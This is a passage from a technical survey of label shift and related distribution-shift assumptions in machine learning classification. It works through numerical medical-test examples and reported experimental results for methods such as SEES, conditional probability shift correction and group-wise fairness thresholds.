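*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) introduced generalized target shift, in which p(y) and p(x|y) can both change. In its location-scale version, a measurement x from class y becomes a(y)x + b(y), so each class can move and stretch by its own amount. Target shift is the case where a(y) = 1 and b(y) = 0 for every class. Satellite images of farmland might fit the location-scale assumption, because crops reflect different amounts of light as the seasons change while roads look much the same.

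This freedom can make the class frequencies ambiguous. Suppose two classes follow bell curves of equal width, centred at −1.5 and 1.5. Among the new inputs, 30% form a curve around −1.5 and 70% form one around 1.5. The first class now makes up 30% if neither class has moved, or 70% if the two have swapped places, and both explanations fit the unlabelled inputs perfectly.

The 2013 paper rules out such cases by requiring the class distributions to stay linearly independent however they move and stretch. Bell curves do not meet this condition. The method also penalises large movements, which favours the first explanation here. That is reasonable if we expect small changes, but we cannot confirm from the unlabelled data that the changes are small.

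### A representation that stays fixed within each class

Images can also change in ways that no simple formula describes. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, require only that some representation g(x) keeps the same distribution within each class. Their example is two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, whose images differ even though the contours of a 7 might look roughly the same in both.

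Once we have such a representation, we can apply the confusion-matrix method to a classifier that uses it, but finding one without labels from the new population is hard. A function that gives every image the same output satisfies the definition but is useless, because its confusion matrix is not invertible. A perfect classifier also satisfies the definition, but it would make the method unnecessary.

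A common approach, the domain-adversarial neural network, trains one network to extract features and a second to predict which population they came from. The first network learns features that make this prediction as hard as possible. If it succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in both populations, so any classifier that uses them predicts each class at the same rate in both. This causes errors when the class frequencies differ. If 50% of people are ill in one population and 10% in the other, the classifier's error rates in the two must add up to at least 40%.

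Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore weight the training examples by class before matching the features. They re-estimate the class weights after each pass through the data, using the classifier's confusion matrix. When they removed 70% of the training examples from half of the classes in the digit collections, the weighting raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, from 83.2% to 92.5%. Using the true class weights gave 94.5%. On the original collections, where the class frequencies were similar, the gain was only 1.75 points.

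These experiments show that class weights improve feature matching. Tachet des Combes and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary target shift correction, so the results do not show how much the weaker assumption gains over target shift. They also reported the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, and a user without new labels could not identify that point.

Matching the weighted features does not guarantee that the classes match. A network could map the new 3s onto the old 8s and the new 8s onto the old 3s, which would also swap the estimated weights. One of their theorems rules this out by assuming that each class occupies its own region of the feature space in both populations, but checking that assumption would require labels for the new data.

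### Factorizable joint shift

He, Yang and Wang proposed factorizable joint shift in 2021 to cover simultaneous changes in inputs and labels. Under this shift, the frequency of each combination of input and label changes by a factor u(x)v(y). If u is constant, this is target shift, and if v is constant, it is covariate shift. Tasche (2026) shows that any such change is equivalent to a target shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, flu might become more common, and then a clinic might start giving appointments only to people with certain symptoms.

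With two classes, the odds of illness change by the same factor at every input, as under target shift, but that factor no longer has to match the change in prevalence. For example, the earlier 0.9/0.9 test was calibrated at a prevalence of 50% and is positive for 18% of a new population.

| Factor applied to the odds of illness | Chance of illness after a positive | Chance of illness after a negative | Prevalence |
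|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 (target shift) | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 90% | 10% | 24.4% |
| 5.86 | 98.1% | 39.4% | 50% |

All three rows fit the test results and satisfy the assumption, and so does every other prevalence between 0% and 100%. As the factor increases from near zero to a very large number, the average chance of illness rises continuously from near 0% to near 100%. The same argument works for X-rays or any other input, as long as no input makes the diagnosis certain. Tasche proved this in 2022 and concluded that factorizable joint shift is not much more general than target shift or covariate shift, even though, unlike them, it does not let us determine the class frequencies.

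However, with two classes, only one number is missing, and a few labels from the new population would give a rough estimate of it. Tasche also suggests taking the class frequencies from an outside source, such as a central bank or a national statistics office, and solving for the factor. If a clinic knew that prevalence was still 50%, it would get a factor of 5.86. The ordinary correction would leave the old posteriors unchanged because prevalence had not changed, even though those posteriors imply that only 24.4% of patients are ill.

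### General conditional shift

One extra condition makes the class frequencies identifiable again. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, assume that p(x|y) changes by a factor h(x) that is the same for every class:

q(x|y) / p(x|y) = h(x)

Because q(x|y) must sum to 1 within each class, h(x) must average 1 over the old members of every class. Factorizable joint shift does not impose this condition.

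The test in the earlier example is positive, unclear or negative for 70%, 20% and 10% of ill people, and for 10%, 20% and 70% of healthy people. Suppose the laboratory's machine ages and turns one in eight clear results, positive or negative, into unclear ones, whoever the patient is. If 10% of patients are ill, the new results are as follows.

| Result | Ill | Healthy | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
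| Positive | 61.25% | 8.75% | 14% |
| Unclear | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Negative | 8.75% | 61.25% | 56% |

The 30% rate of unclear results again rules out target shift. But general conditional shift holds, because in both classes unclear results become 1.5 times as common and clear results 0.875 times as common.

EM still gives the correct prevalence of 10%, even if it uses the old rates. The factor h(x) cancels when we calculate the posterior, so the usual correction for a new class prior remains exact. At the true prevalence, the corrected posteriors average to that prevalence, so EM stops there. The confusion-matrix method gives an estimate that is too low. If we count positives as ill and everything else as healthy, it uses the old sensitivity of 70% and false positive rate of 10%, and gives (0.14 − 0.1)/0.6, or 6.7%.

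Lang and Liu prove that the class frequencies and h(x) are both identifiable if the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent and every class still occurs. Their method avoids estimating h(x). Tasche reaches the same condition by looking for a version of factorizable joint shift that EM can solve. He also extends EM to numerical labels.

The assumption is stricter than it looks. Lang and Liu motivate it with COVID-19, after which people with a given disease may have had different symptoms. Suppose 60% of flu patients and 30% of cold patients used to cough, and coughing becomes 1.5 times as common in both groups. The share without a cough then falls from 40% to 10% among flu patients and from 70% to 55% among cold patients. The assumption fails because these shares change by different factors. In the laboratory example it holds only because ill and healthy people had the same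 share of unclear results to begin with.

### When prevalence rises only among older patients

The subclass problem, here with age groups as the subclasses, is another way for p(x|y) to change. Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of younger and older patients, and a disease becomes more common only among the older ones. Older people with the disease are less likely to have a fever, so fever becomes less common among patients with the disease.

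| | Younger, before and after | Older, before | Older, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Fever among the ill | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Fever among the healthy | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fever among everyone | 18% | 15% | 25% |
| Chance of illness given a fever | 50% | 40% | 72% |

Before the change, half of the ill patients were older, so 75% of ill patients had a fever. Afterwards, three-quarters were older, so 67.5% had a fever. Target shift therefore fails for the clinic as a whole, although it holds within each age group.

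A clinic that ignored age would see fevers in 21.5% of its patients and estimate prevalence as (0.215 − 0.1)/(0.75 − 0.1), or 17.7%, when the true figure is 20%. The errors for individual patients are larger. If the clinic used 17.7% to correct a model that includes age, the estimated chance of illness would be 66% for a younger patient with a fever and 56% for an older one. The true chances are 50% and 72%, so the correction wrongly ranks the younger patient as more at risk.

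The same method gives the right answer for each age group: (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 10% for younger patients and (0.25 − 0.1)/0.5 = 30% for older ones. Tasche (2023) describes this as a confusion-matrix method for each stratum and suggests using it to check whether target shift holds. If it holds for all the recorded inputs, dividing patients by age should not change the overall estimate, apart from sampling error. Here the estimate changes from 17.7% to 20%.

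Stratifying requires enough labelled cases to measure the error rates in every group, and it works only for characteristics that the clinic records. Recording blood pressure would help with the exercise test whose accuracy depended on it, but if patients differ in disease severity and nobody records it, the clinic can't stratify by severity.

### Finding out which inputs shifted

In the age example, we knew which characteristic mattered. Sparse joint shift, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, assumes only that there are a few such inputs, z, and that the distribution of the other inputs given y and z, p(x|y,z), stays fixed. Their method, SEES, searches for both the shifted inputs and the weights that best reproduce the new inputs.

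This works only if few inputs shift. Two competing explanations may involve different sets of shifted inputs, and only the inputs outside both sets can help decide between them. If each explanation can involve more than half the inputs, there may be none left. The remaining inputs must also have linearly independent distributions across the classes.

Chen and colleagues tested SEES on COVID-19 data with equal numbers of younger and older people. In training, 40% of each group tested positive, and the researchers raised this to 50% of younger people and 80% of older people. SEES correctly identified age as the shifted input. The mean squared error of its weights was 0.002, compared with 0.144 for the confusion-matrix method and 0.573 for a covariate shift method. The accuracy of their prediction model changed by 15.5 points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, the confusion-matrix method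 26.3 and the covariate shift method 1.6.

They also tested it on naturally occurring shifts between US states and between years. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, of the estimated change in a model's accuracy.

| | Employment, between states | Income, between states | Insurance, between years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES, continuous version | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| SEES, discrete version | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
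| Confusion matrix (target shift) | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Covariate shift method | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The 66% reduction in error mentioned earlier is relative to the covariate shift method on the insurance data. The largest improvement over the confusion-matrix method is 44%, and the discrete version of SEES did slightly worse than that method on the insurance data. Both versions also did slightly worse than the confusion-matrix method when only the class frequencies changed. Allowing for changes that have not happened adds parameters to estimate, which adds noise.

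### Conditional probability shift

If a researcher already knows which inputs matter, the search is unnecessary. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, assume that p(y|z) changes for chosen inputs z while p(x|y,z) stays fixed. They leave out the case where only p(z) changes, because the posterior then stays the same and needs no correction. Otherwise, the new posterior is proportional to

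p(y|x,z) × q(y|z) / p(y|z)

This is the usual correction, with a separate class weight for each value of z. In their example, the share of people who are ill falls from 20% to 10% among those aged 40 or under and rises from 40% to 50% among those over 40. If the groups are equally large, 30% of people are ill both before and after, so a correction based only on overall class frequencies would do nothing, even though every uncertain diagnosis should change.

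Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate q(y|z) by fitting a logistic regression with EM. This allows z to include several inputs or a continuous one, such as exact age, without a separate estimate for every value. However, the regression requires an assumption about how prevalence varies with z.

They tested the method on records of intensive care patients, making a disease equally common in both age groups for training and then more common among patients over 60. The table gives their results for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), with logistic regression as the original classifier.

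| Prevalence among older patients | No correction | Confusion matrix | EM | SEES | Conditional probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 35% | 0.510 | 0.578 | 0.567 | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| 5% to 75% | 0.508 | 0.612 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.796 |
| 20% to 90% | 0.582 | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.855 | 0.845 |

The new method was much better than either target shift method after the larger changes, but only slightly better after the smallest one. SEES was worse than both target shift methods in the first row, even though its assumption was correct and theirs was not. It may have had too few examples of the disease to learn from, since it did much better when 20% of the training patients were ill. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk created the shift by sampling patients according to age and diagnosis, which guarantees that p(x|y,z) stays fixed.

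### Prior shift within demographic groups

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) make the same assumption, with z as a demographic group, and study how the shift affects fairness measures. Equalized odds requires a classifier to have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every group. Neither rate depends on prevalence, so a classifier that meets this standard in training still meets it after the shift.

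Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in every group, and predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value. Both of these quantities can change. If the clinic flagged everyone with a fever, the share of younger patients flagged would stay at 18%. Among older patients, the share flagged would rise from 15% to 25%, and the positive predictive value would rise from 40% to 72%.

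When prevalence changes in a group, the share of patients flagged changes by that amount times the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. This difference is 0.8 for younger patients and 0.5 for older ones. A classifier that flagged both groups equally often before prevalence rose will still do so only if the rise in percentage points is 1.6 times as large for older patients as for younger ones.

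Changing prevalence by the same factor in each group does not generally preserve parity, contrary to another remark by Asiaee and Aryan. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in one group, 63% and 13% in the other, and prevalence is 10% in both. It flags 18% of each group. If prevalence doubles in both, it flags 26% of the first and 23% of the second.

They estimate each group's new prevalence, correct its posteriors and choose a threshold for each group that restores demographic parity. On census data they resampled to create the shift, this reduced the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 18.9 to 1.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

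Most of this improvement probably comes from the new thresholds. In a test on synthetic data, the parity gap was 10.6 points with no changes, 2.3 with new thresholds alone and 2.0 with corrected posteriors as well. This makes sense because the correction does not change the order of patients within a group, and anyone can count positive predictions without knowing who is ill. Estimating prevalence is more useful for choosing among thresholds that satisfy parity, since their error rates depend on how many people in each group are ill. But restoring parity widened the gap in equalized odds from 2.9 to about 15 points.
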